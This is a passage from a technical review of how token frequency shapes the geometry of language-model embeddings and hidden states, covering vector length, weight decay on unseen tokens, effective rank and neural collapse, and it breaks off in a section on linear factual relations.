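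## How token frequency changes the length of token vectors

Token vectors share a common component but differ in length, and some of that difference is related to token frequency. Published results disagree on how length changes with frequency. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* treats it as established that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, found that frequent tokens have longer vectors. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that length rises with frequency and then falls.

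These studies measured different matrices at different stages of training. The table compares their results with those of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, whose Coupled Adam reversed the sign of the relationship between token frequency and vector length.

| Study | Vectors measured | Training tokens | Length as frequency increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Adam | Tied, 125 million parameters | 20 billion | Falls (correlation −0.66) |
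| Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Coupled Adam | Tied, 125 million parameters | 20 billion | Rises (correlation 0.77) |
| Lopardo and colleagues | Untied input, OLMo-1B | 20 billion | Flat, mostly between 0.8 and 1.0 |
| Lopardo and colleagues | Untied output, OLMo-1B | 20 billion | Rises, then falls |
| Lopardo and colleagues | Tied, OLMo-1B | 20 billion | Rises, then falls |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | Input, 1 billion parameters | 200 billion | Rises throughout |

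The idea that frequent tokens have short vectors comes partly from older word vectors. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied skip-gram, a method that learns one vector per word by predicting the words around it. They found that the squared length of a word's vector encodes its information gain, which measures how far the words near it differ from the text as a whole:

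$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_c p(c \mid w)\,\ln\frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}.$$

Here $p(c)$ is the frequency of word $c$, and $p(c \mid w)$ is its frequency among the neighbours of $w$. Suppose a text contains only two context words, each making up half of it. A word that occurs equally often beside both has an information gain of 0, while the gain is 0.37 nats if one of them makes up 90% of the word's neighbours. A word such as "the" occurs beside almost everything, so it has a low gain and a short vector.

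Frequency and information gain are related but distinct. A word that occurs only a few times has few recorded neighbours, which makes its measured gain too high. Oyama and colleagues removed these spurious effects of frequency and still found the relationship between vector length and information gain. Their theory also covers networks with a softmax output, so it may explain why the most frequent tokens have shorter output vectors in OLMo-1B. It does not account for how much training an input vector has received.

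### Why input and output vectors train differently

A token's input vector affects the loss only when the token appears in the input text, so its gradient is zero in every other batch. Its output vector receives a gradient at every step, even if the token never occurs.

Jaiswal and colleagues calculated how often an input vector receives a gradient. If a token has frequency $f$ and a batch contains $n$ tokens drawn independently, the chance that the token is missing from the batch is $(1-f)^n$. Over $\tau$ training steps, the expected number of updates is therefore

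$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \tau\left(1-(1-f)^n\right) \approx \tau f n \quad \text{when } fn \text{ is small}.$$

Jaiswal and colleagues applied the formula to 200 billion training tokens in batches of 16,384, using token frequencies from a collection of Wikipedia articles. By this approximation, a token that occurred once in about 120 million tokens would receive about 1,660 updates, and one that made up 0.83% of the text would receive 1.66 billion. They describe this as a disparity of six orders of magnitude in gradient signal.

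That figure is the ratio of the two frequencies, not of the update counts. An input vector gets at most one update per step, and this training run has only 12.2 million steps, so the update counts differ by a factor of about 7,400. Each update to the common token's vector combines gradients from about 136 occurrences, but Adam's scaling offsets much of the resulting difference in size.

How unevenly tokens receive updates also depends on batch size. In a batch of 16,384 tokens, the 50,000th token of the idealised Zipf vocabulary has a 2.8% chance of appearing. In the much larger Pythia batches, the chance is 97.5%, so almost every token in that vocabulary would receive an update at nearly every step.

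In the one-billion-parameter model that Jaiswal and colleagues trained, the average length of input vectors increased steadily from the rarest to the most common of ten frequency groups, and lengths varied more among rare tokens. As training continued, the vectors of rare tokens became shorter while those of common tokens kept growing. The relationship between frequency and length would therefore be much weaker early in training than at the end, which fits the flat curve for OLMo-1B's input vectors after 20 billion tokens.

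Jaiswal and colleagues also tried to compensate for the lack of updates. Their TIDE design adds further tables of token vectors and feeds a weighted mixture of them into every layer. With eight extra tables, the loss fell by 0.704 nats on the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.068 nats on the most frequent tenth. The relative reductions were 9.0% and 2.4%, so the higher baseline loss of rare tokens does not fully explain the difference. However, the extra tables add parameters and give every layer direct access to the token's identity, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of more updates.

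### What tying does to the shared vectors

A tied embedding receives gradients from both the input and output sides. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B model, the output side contributed about 70% of the total gradient norm over the first 1,000 steps.

The difference is visible in an untied OLMo-1B model, where the input and output embedding matrices change independently. By step 20,000, the average cosine similarity between a token's vector and its starting vector was 0.87 for the input matrix and 0.56 for the output matrix. Most of this gap opened in the first few thousand steps, and later both matrices changed at similar rates. The output vectors of Pythia-1B changed even faster at the start.

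Lopardo and colleagues tested whether a tied embedding is more similar to an untied model's input or output embedding by fitting a linear map between embeddings and measuring the similarity of matching token vectors. The tied OLMo-1B embedding had an average similarity of 0.719 to the untied OLMo model's output embedding and 0.525 to its input embedding. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has tied embeddings, the similarities to Pythia-2.8B's output and input embeddings were 0.637 and 0.507. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the same corpus, so tying was not the only difference between them.

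The tied embedding also resembles the untied output embedding in how vector length varies with token frequency. After 10,000 training steps, length in both embeddings increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then decreased for the most frequent tokens. The untied input vectors had barely changed in length.

Lopardo and colleagues then tested the role of the gradients by multiplying the input gradients of a tied model by five. After 10,000 steps, the embedding's similarity to the untied input embedding rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output embedding fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small, and each setting had only one run. If the gradients had otherwise kept their original proportions, the multiplication would have raised the input share to about 68% of the total. The embedding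 still resembled the output embedding much more closely, so the relative size of the gradients is probably only part of the explanation.

This imbalance may make the first layers less effective, because they have to process vectors shaped mainly for prediction. Lopardo and colleagues trained a simple translator to predict the model's final output from the hidden state at each layer. At the input layer, its predictions differed from the final output by 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The gap narrowed in later layers. Increasing the input gradients did not consistently improve performance on other tasks.

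The two results for tied embeddings trained with standard methods remain hard to reconcile. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that rare tokens tended to have longer vectors, while in OLMo-1B vector length rises with token frequency over much of the range. Both models had trained on about 20 billion tokens. A single correlation cannot describe a curve that rises and then falls, and its sign depends on how many tokens lie on each side of the peak. The models also differed in size and training settings, any of which could move the peak.

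### Weight decay on rare and unseen tokens

Weight decay explains how the input vectors of rare tokens can shrink during training. It acts even on parameters without a gradient, and if a token never appears, nothing else changes its untied input vector. With a learning rate $\eta_t$ at step $t$ and a decay strength $\lambda$, its length after $T$ steps is

$$\lVert e^{(T)}\rVert = \lVert e^{(0)}\rVert \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda).$$

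Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, compared this formula with OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the OLMo family. The model's peak learning rate was 0.0004 and its decay strength was 0.1, so each step at the peak rate multiplies the length by 0.99996, which halves it about every 17,300 steps. The model trained for roughly 1.22 million steps with a learning rate that fell over time, and the products $\eta_t\lambda$ add up to 26 or 27. A total of 26.3 would reduce a starting length of 0.9 to about $3.4 \times 10^{-12}$.

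The released model contains 251 input vectors with lengths close to zero, and 250 of them are between $3.23 \times 10^{-12}$ and $3.50 \times 10^{-12}$. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training corpus, while every token that did occur had a vector with a length between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample covers less than a hundredth of a percent of the 5.13 trillion training tokens, so it is weak evidence that the 251 tokens never occurred in training. The narrow range of the 250 lengths is stronger evidence. If training had only shrunk these vectors by a common factor, their lengths would have kept the relative spread they had at initialisation. The measured spread was 1.59%, close to the 1.56% expected from random initialisation. The remaining vector, with a length of $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$, may belong to a token that did appear during training.

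The size of the effect depends heavily on the stage of training. With OLMoE's settings, an unseen token's vector would still have about 70% of its starting length after 10,000 steps, so the effect measured at that point would be modest.

Liu and colleagues confirmed that the input vectors of unseen tokens shrink only when the embeddings are untied and subject to weight decay. They trained four small models, one for each combination of tied or untied embeddings with or without decay, and gave each model 500 vocabulary entries that never appeared in the data. In the untied model with decay, the input vectors of these 500 tokens shrank to about 41% of their starting length after 3,000 steps, as the formula predicts, while the tokens' output vectors kept a normal length. In the other three models, all 500 input vectors kept a normal length.

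Released models show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues searched 291 public model repositories for input vectors shorter than $10^{-6}$, counting only tokens that the tokeniser can produce from text. They found such vectors in none of the 101 tied models and in 67 of the 190 untied ones (35.3%). The affected tokens include pieces of Telugu and Basque words and markers used in chat formats. A token with a near-zero input vector can still have an ordinary output vector. In a sample of 979 of these tokens, 92% had an output vector at least 0.3 times as long as the vocabulary's median.

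In a transformer, a near-zero vector in the middle of a text does little damage because the first attention layer adds information from earlier positions. But some recurrent models multiply their stored state by a value computed from the current token, and that value vanishes when the token's vector is close to zero. The gradient can then become so large that standard training software discards the batch. This happened on about 20% of steps when Liu and colleagues continued training one such model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on Telugu text. OLMo 2, a later model in the OLMo family, exempts its embeddings from weight decay.

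Rare tokens that do appear are an intermediate case. In Jaiswal and colleagues' example, the rarest token occurs about once every 7,400 steps. With OLMoE's peak learning rate and weight decay, its input vector would lose a quarter of its length between occurrences. In Pythia-sized batches, the same token would occur about once every 57 steps, and its vector would lose 0.2% of its length. Batch size could therefore change the relationship between length and frequency even with the same training text.

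An earlier study, *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024), tested how weight decay affects predictions by training several versions of Apple's 270-million-parameter OpenELM model on film reviews with different decay strengths. Stronger decay left the loss on frequent tokens almost unchanged but raised it substantially on rare ones. This effect was largely hidden in the average loss but clear in a second measure that weighted every token in the vocabulary equally. The decay applied to the whole model, so the result does not show that shorter token vectors caused the higher loss.

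### Movement of token vectors during training

Token vectors that end training with the same length may have moved very differently during it. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* leaves out the early part of training, averages each token's vectors over the remaining checkpoints and measures their variance as the mean distance from that average. In four Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and two SmolLM2 models, token frequency correlated negatively with this variance, meaning that the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their averages.

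The apparent conflict with the finding that rare tokens receive few updates disappears in large batches, where even rare tokens receive regular updates and Adam gives them steps about as large as those of frequent tokens. The average loss depends less on a rare token's vector, so training corrects its random steps less strongly. A token that never appeared would not drift in this way, and its input vector would only shrink.

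The measure also combines random movement with steady change, and it depends on vector length. A vector that steadily grows, shrinks or turns will lie far from its average even if it hardly fluctuates. The same proportional change also produces a larger distance in a longer vector. Dividing the distances by vector length and removing steady trends would show how much of the correlation reflects random movement.

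The paper suggests two reasons why the correlation was much weaker in the EuroBERT models, which learn to fill in masked words. Half of the words are masked during training, which changes the gradients, and the training data are more evenly split between languages. The second reason would support a role for token frequency, but the models being compared also differ in training task and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

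In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) analysed models whose parameters start very close to zero. They found that a token's input vector first reflects which outputs usually go with that token, regardless of the other words. Later, it also reflects combinations of the token with one, two or more words of context. In a task where the model adds numbers, the number vectors first formed an ordered line and later separated into odd and even groups.

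Their explanation is that the gradient terms for richer contexts contain more factors taken from the embeddings. If these factors are around 0.01, each additional one makes a term about 100 times smaller. As the parameters grow during training, the terms for richer contexts catch up. Michaelov and colleagues found a similar order in model predictions, from single words to longer sequences.

In this analysis, the expected gradient of a token's input vector equals the token's frequency times an average over the texts that contain it. Under plain gradient descent, the token's frequency therefore determines how fast its vector changes, and its contexts determine the direction. Vectors of frequent tokens should come to reflect richer contexts earlier than those of rare tokens with similar uses. Adam's rescaling would reduce this difference in speed, but the theory of Yao and colleagues covers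 only gradient descent in infinitely small steps.

### Training settings, output geometry and performance

If token frequency alone determined the geometry of the output embedding, models trained on the same text would have similar geometry. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small OLMo-style models on the same corpus, the Pile. The models had 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters and trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They also varied the batch size, weight decay and learning rate.

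Their main measure was effective rank, which estimates how many directions the output embedding really uses. It starts from the matrix's singular values $\sigma_k$, which describe how strongly the matrix extends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares $q_k$, and the effective rank is

$$R = \exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\right).$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one makes up 90% of their sum and the other 10%, the effective rank falls to 1.38. Kulkarni and colleagues divided the effective rank by the largest possible rank to compare models of different widths.

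Smaller batches lowered effective rank, especially in the smallest models, and weaker weight decay also lowered it. Changing the learning rate by factors of up to 100 had little effect. Models trained on more text had higher effective rank, but they also had larger batches, because all models in that comparison trained for the same number of steps. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of more text from the effect of larger batches.

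Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients in small batches and push many output vectors in similar directions. Larger batches would average out some of this imbalance. The explanation is plausible, but they never changed the token frequencies, so their results don't show how much the geometry would change if those frequencies were more even. They did find that the same corpus can produce very different geometry under different training settings.

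Stronger weight decay keeps a few directions from dominating the output embedding and spreads its vectors over more of the space. In an untied input embedding, it shrinks the vectors of tokens that rarely or never appear.

Architecture may also matter. Pythia-14M, a very small model, gets worse near the end of training as its effective rank drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration, except that its attention and MLP run one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither its loss nor its effective rank deteriorated. Another version, trained on 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32, had a much lower effective rank, but its loss did not get worse either. Low rank alone was therefore not enough to cause the decline. With so few runs, the comparison cannot show that parallel attention caused Pythia-14M's decline.

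Effective rank also did not reliably predict performance. Models with a higher rank generally had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank varied from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Among those with 4 million parameters and a loss around 6.5, it varied from 10% to 80%. Some of the smallest models performed well with weak decay and a very low rank.

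When Kulkarni and colleagues compressed the models by storing their weights with fewer bits, the smallest models with the lowest effective rank lost the most accuracy. But neither effective rank nor the original loss reliably predicted the results of fine-tuning on Python code.

The isotropy score was even less informative, staying near 0.5 for most models and changing mainly with weight decay. The hidden states after the last layer varied much less than the output embeddings, and models with similar hidden-state geometry often had very different output embeddings.

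## How token frequency relates to the spread of hidden states

A token has only one output vector, but a model computes a new hidden state every time the token is about to occur. These hidden states may lie close together or far apart. In language models, this spread persists for several reasons, including uneven token frequencies, although research on image classifiers led to the prediction that it would disappear within each class with enough training.

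### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image network on seven datasets with equally many examples per class. They kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The vectors in the last layer settled into a simple pattern, which they named neural collapse:

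- All images of one class ended up with nearly the same vector.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, became equally long, and the angles between them became equal and as large as possible.
- Each class's output vector lined up with its class average.
- The network came to choose the class whose average was nearest.

With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two class averages approaches $-1/(C-1)$, so the averages of three classes end up 120 degrees apart. Cars are then as far from trucks as from dogs, and the arrangement doesn't show which classes are similar.

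*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) analyses a simplified network with some large classes and some small ones. As the difference in size grows, the output vectors of the small classes move closer together, and beyond a certain size ratio they become identical. This effect, called minority collapse, resembles Gao and colleagues' account, in which training pushes the vectors of rare tokens in similar directions.

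Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, treated next-token prediction as classification, where each token in the vocabulary is a class and a hidden state belongs to the class of the token that comes next. They list four conditions for neural collapse that language modelling violates. First, a symmetric arrangement of $C$ classes needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, but vocabularies have far more tokens than hidden states have dimensions. Second, the classes differ in size. In TinyStories, the synthetic children's stories they used, a token occurs 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. Third, the same context can precede different tokens. More than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of these. Fourth, most language models are trained for only a few passes over their data and never approach zero loss.

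Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters. Larger models and longer training reduced the spread of hidden states within each token's class relative to the distance between classes, though the collapse was only partial. Models with less spread had lower validation loss. The predictions of larger models also more often matched a simple rule that picks the token whose average hidden state is nearest. Across 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of the training data, the spread explained 19% of the variance in validation loss.

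The trend with model size depends on how they measured spread. For two tokens with average hidden states $\mu_c$ and $\mu_{c'}$ and variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_{c'}^2$, they used

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^4}.$$

The standard measure uses a square instead of the fourth power. Doubling every hidden state leaves the standard measure unchanged but cuts this measure to a quarter, even though the relative positions stay the same. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, describes an earlier version of the study that used the same measure and reported a 145-fold improvement across Pythia sizes. The larger models' greater width alone accounted for a factor of 64, and with the standard measure the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Wu and Papyan's models differ 16-fold in width, so the measure may exaggerate their trend too. This problem does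 not affect the agreement with the nearest-average rule.

### Context, token identity and category

Abrahao divided the variance of hidden states into three parts in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The hidden states come from the second-to-last layer while the models read Wikipedia articles. A standard clustering method, k-means, sorted the tokens into ten categories with similar average hidden states. The total variance is then proportional to

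$$\underbrace{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}_{\text{context}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_c n_c\,\lVert\mu_c-m_{k(c)}\rVert^2}_{\text{token identity}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k N_k\,\lVert m_k-\bar h\rVert^2}_{\text{category}} .$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of times token $c$ occurs as the next token, $k(c)$ is its category, $m_k$ is the average hidden state of category $k$, $N_k$ is the number of times that category occurs, and $\bar h$ is the overall average hidden state.

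Suppose hidden states have one dimension and four tokens occur twice each: "cat" at 1 and 5, "dog" at 3 and 7, "ran" at −5 and −1, and "sat" at −7 and −3. The total variance is 21. Differences between occurrences of the same token contribute 4, differences between tokens of the same category (noun or verb) contribute 1, and the difference between the two categories contributes 16. Token-level neural collapse would reduce the variance between occurrences of the same token from 4 to zero.

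Language models have almost the opposite proportions. The table gives the shares for some of the models on two samples of text, one with many more tokens than the other.

| Model | Tokens covered | Context | Token identity | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 559 | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 24,403 | 82.9% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 559 | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24,403 | 87.4% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
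| GPT-2 Small | 525 | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 26,413 | 90.7% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 503 | 80.2% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25,266 | 80.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 525 | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |

Context accounts for 79% to 91% of the variance in every model except GPT-2 XL, whose category averages lie almost on a single line. The shares show no consistent trend with model size. Abrahao argues that models use the context variance to store information about the preceding text, and that its large share does not reflect unfinished collapse.

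The shares are also stable when the number of covered tokens rises about 45-fold, but this provides little evidence about rare tokens, because each token is weighted by how often it occurs. Under the idealised Zipf law, the 559 most frequent tokens would still account for about 65% of the weight in a sample covering 24,403 tokens.

Directions that hold a small share of the variance can still matter for predictions. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia-1B's final hidden states, and the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. When they removed only those ten directions, accuracy was 84.9%.

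The categories may also partly reflect the clustering method, because k-means finds clusters in any elongated cloud of points. Abrahao found that k-means reproduced 57% to 92% of the apparent separation between categories on random clouds with the same covariance as the real data. Grouping tokens by part of speech, which requires no clustering, gave a similar division of the variance.

### The average cosine between categories

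Some studies have treated the average cosine between category vectors as evidence of neural collapse. Abrahao showed that this average is fixed in advance. Subtract the common mean from $K$ category averages and write $v_k$ for the results. They add up to zero, so

$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_k v_k\Big\rVert^2=\sum_k\lVert v_k\rVert^2+\sum_{j\neq k}v_j\cdot v_k .$$

If every $v_k$ has length $r$, the first sum is $Kr^2$ and the second is $K(K-1)r^2$ times the average cosine, so the average cosine must be $-1/(K-1)$. For ten categories this is −1/9, or about −0.11, whatever the model has learned. Random groupings of the same tokens score at least as well as the average of −0.10 that Abrahao's earlier version presented as a sign of collapse.

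The identity fixes only the average cosine. Individual cosines can still vary widely, but neural collapse requires them all to be equal. Papyan and colleagues checked for this equality in image classifiers. In Wu and Papyan's models, the cosines varied more relative to their average as the models grew.

### Distinct tokens and total occurrences

A category can be large in two senses. Function words are few but occur very often, while names are numerous but mostly rare. In Abrahao's theory, these two quantities affect training in different ways. The loss is an average over positions in the text, so a category counts in proportion to its total occurrences. Weight decay penalises the squared length of every token's output vector, however often the token occurs. If category $k$ contains $|S_k|$ distinct tokens with the average output vector $\bar w_k$, and $\delta_c$ is the difference between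 a token's vector and that average, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_c\lVert w_c\rVert^2=\sum_k|S_k|\,\lVert\bar w_k\rVert^2+\sum_c\lVert\delta_c\rVert^2 .$$

A long average vector therefore costs more in a category with more distinct tokens.

Abrahao solved the two-category case exactly and found that the length of each category's average vector is inversely proportional to the number of distinct tokens in that category. A category of 100 tokens would have an average vector four times as long as a category of 400, even if the 400-token category made up most of the text. The derivation treats the hidden states as free variables. It also assumes that the choice of token within a category does not depend on context, an assumption that Abrahao's measurements contradict.

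The predicted ordering nevertheless appeared in the output vectors of four trained models. In all 24 comparisons, categories with more distinct tokens tended to have shorter average vectors, with a median correlation of −0.54. Holding total occurrences constant changed the median only to −0.50. When the number of distinct tokens was held constant instead, the relationship between total occurrences and vector length had no consistent sign. On logarithmic scales, however, the slopes of vector length against the number of distinct tokens were between −0.03 and −0.36, much shallower than the −1 of the two-category solution.

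Weight decay may not be the only cause. Averaging more vectors cancels more of their differences, which by itself makes the average shorter. The Coupled Adam experiments showed that Adam's uneven scaling also affects the lengths of output vectors. Training models without weight decay would help separate these explanations, but Abrahao did not do this.

### Frequency-matched shuffles

Categories with more total occurrences tended to have average hidden states closer to the overall mean. The correlation between occurrences and distance from the mean was negative in all 14 models and averaged −0.61. This may only reflect which tokens the categories contain. The average hidden states of individual frequent tokens already lie closer to the overall mean, with correlations of −0.25 to −0.38, so the average for any group of frequent tokens does too. Part of that closeness may be because frequent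 tokens contribute most to the overall mean.

To test this, Abrahao divided the tokens into four frequency bands and shuffled the category labels within each band. The shuffled categories kept their sizes and roughly their frequencies but no longer grouped similar tokens. They still produced an average correlation of −0.44, about 70% of the original.

The real categories had a stronger correlation than the shuffled average in 13 of 14 models, so something beyond token frequency may contribute. But four bands match frequency only coarsely. Under the idealised Zipf law, the most frequent quarter of 559 tokens spans a 140-fold range of frequencies, so some of the remaining difference could come from frequency. The angles between categories showed no effect beyond what the shuffles produced.

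### How much a choice depends on context

Within a category, the distance between tokens' average hidden states follows something other than frequency. Abrahao relates it to conditional information, which measures how much the context helps the model choose among the category's tokens:

$$I_k = H(\bar q_k)-\mathbb{E}_h\,H\big(q_k(h)\big).$$

Here $q_k(h)$ contains the model's probabilities for the tokens of category $k$ at hidden state $h$, rescaled to add up to 1, $\bar q_k$ is their average over contexts, and $H$ is entropy. For a category of two tokens, $I_k$ is 0 if the model gives each token a probability of 50% in every context. It is 0.37 nats if the model gives one token 90% in half of the contexts and the other token 90% in the rest, even though each token still averages 50%.

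A fixed preference needs no spread in the hidden states, because the output vectors can encode it. A preference that changes with context is possible only if the hidden states differ. For two tokens, Abrahao proved that the variance $D$ of the hidden states satisfies

$$D\;\geq\;\frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I,$$

where $\bar q$ is the average probability of one of the tokens and $R$ is the length of the difference between their output vectors. With $R=1$, the bound for the 90% example is 1.47. The actual variance must be at least 4.8, because the difference between the two logits has to alternate between 2.2 and −2.2. The bound is loose, but it rules out complete collapse wherever the choice depends on context. For categories of more than two tokens, a similar bound remains a conjecture.

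Abrahao tested the relationship in four models with four ways of forming categories. In all 16 combinations, token averages were more spread out in categories with higher conditional information. With 50 categories, the correlation was 0.755 after controlling for total occurrences, the number of distinct tokens and the entropy of the tokens' overall frequencies. The total variance within a category had no consistent relationship with conditional information. The proof concerns total variance, so it does not explain why the relationship appears specifically in the spread between token averages.

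Both quantities come from the same model, which alone could make them correlate. Abrahao therefore replaced the model's probabilities with counts from the text and still found a correlation of 0.68. For categories based on part of speech, one model's conditional information also predicted the spread in a different model, with a median correlation of 0.76 across 12 pairings.

These results favour the account in which a property other than frequency shapes the geometry, at least for differences between tokens of the same category. They are correlational, because Abrahao changed neither frequency nor conditional information in the training text.

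### Changes during training

The share of variance between categories changes a great deal during training. Abrahao fixed the categories using the final checkpoint and measured this share at earlier ones.

| Stage | Pythia | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | About 3% | 0.2% |
| Early peak | 15% to 21%, by step 512 | 20.1% at about 1 billion tokens |
| Minimum | 5.7% to 6.5%, at steps 4,000 to 32,000 | 8.3% at 21 billion tokens |
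| Later | 1.5 to 1.8 times the minimum in four of six sizes | 12.4% at 1.3 trillion tokens, 10.8% at 4 trillion |

In Pythia, the share barely changes until step 16, then multiplies between steps 32 and 64. This happens at every model size with enough checkpoints to show it. By step 64, a Pythia model has processed about 134 million tokens, and even the 50,000th most frequent token in the idealised Zipf vocabulary would have appeared about 235 times. The common timing suggests that the data matter more than model size, but all Pythia models were also trained on the same text in the same order.

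The recovery is less consistent. Pythia-1B ended at 4.6%, below the minimum of the other sizes, and Abrahao has no explanation. The share in Pythia-6.9B rose by only 12%. For OLMo-2-1B, Abrahao set four criteria before analysing the trained checkpoints. The model met three, including the early peak and the partial recovery.

Li and colleagues found a different sequence of phases in Pythia and OLMo models. The effective rank of the final hidden states dropped sharply at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again as variance concentrated in fewer directions. During the growth phase, the models' predictions became more similar to the statistics of short word sequences. The two studies may describe related changes, since effective rank would fall and then rise if variance first concentrated in category differences and later shifted towards context. But Li and colleagues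 did not separate categories, and neither study matched the phases checkpoint by checkpoint.

Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in a small linear model. The model separated frequent classes first, and its predictions for them became more confident, which increased the effective rank. It then had to reuse existing directions to separate the rare classes. The strongest directions grew fastest, and the effective rank fell. This final compression disappeared if all classes were equally frequent, or if the model had as many dimensions as classes. Uneven frequencies can therefore cause this compression in a simple model, but Li and colleagues did not change token frequencies in a language model.

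Most long contexts occur only once in training, so each has a single correct next token. Neural collapse theory predicts that such training should erase similarities between contexts with different next tokens, yet language models clearly represent these similarities. To study this discrepancy, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (*Structure Before Collapse*, 2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages with known categories. In the simplest language, each of the 800 inputs combined one of two colours with one of four shapes, and each of the eight combinations had its own label. After 30 passes through the data, inputs that shared a colour or shape had similar hidden states. After 10,000 passes, the largest models had moved close to the symmetric arrangement in which the hidden states for different labels are all equally far apart.

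The eight labels were equally common, so category structure can appear and fade without uneven frequencies. In a second language, the frequencies of verb categories followed a Zipf distribution. The similarities again appeared early and weakened later, but the final arrangement stayed irregular. Zhao and colleagues attribute this irregularity to less stable learning under uneven frequencies.

None of Zhao and colleagues' languages showed the recovery that Abrahao measured, possibly because the training differed. Zhao and colleagues repeated the same examples thousands of times, with one correct answer for each input. Language models are trained on most text only a few times, and short contexts often recur with different continuations. Choosing the right continuation therefore continues to depend on context, which on Abrahao's account prevents the hidden states from collapsing.

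### The missing rare tokens

Abrahao included only tokens that occurred at least 50 times as the next token in the sample. This left 503 to 559 tokens in the smaller sample and 24,403 to 26,413 in the larger one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so even the larger sample leaves out about half of them, mostly the rarest ones.

Lowering the cut-off would not solve this. If a token occurs only once in the sample, its average hidden state is its only hidden state, so its context variance would be zero and the formula would attribute the whole difference to token identity. A fair comparison needs the same number of occurrences for rare and frequent tokens.

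Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, took ten sentences for each of 500 words and calculated the radius of the smallest sphere containing the word's ten BERT hidden states. The radius correlated with log frequency at 0.63, so rarer words tended to occupy smaller regions. Rarer words were also easier to identify. A simple classifier that had seen one example of each word misidentified 3% of test cases for words with 100 to 1,000 occurrences in BERT's training data, and 40% for words with over 10 million.

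Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, repeated the measurement on 39,621 words and found almost the same correlation, 0.62. Frequent words usually have more meanings, which could explain their wider spread. On a smaller set of words, they found that the number of dictionary senses explained 45% of the variance in radius, and adding frequency raised this to 58%.

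The wider spread also affects comparisons of meaning. Zhou and colleagues gave BERT pairs of sentences that used the same word and chose the cosine cut-off that best separated same from different meanings. Among the most frequent words, human judges found the same meaning in 54% of pairs, but using the cut-off classified only 25% of pairs as having the same meaning.

These results cannot fill the gap in Abrahao's measurements, because Zhou and colleagues grouped hidden states by the word BERT was processing, while Abrahao grouped them by the word that came next. A rare word may have similar hidden states wherever it appears, even if the contexts leading up to it vary widely.

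### Co-occurrence and linear relations

The frequency of pairs of terms also relates to geometry. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For some relations, a single linear formula approximates how the model gets from the subject to the answer:

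$$o \approx Ws+b,$$

where $s$ is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer and $o$ is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. Merullo and colleagues estimated $W$ and $b$ for each relation from eight examples. They then used the formula to edit the hidden state of one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits measures how well the linear formula works.

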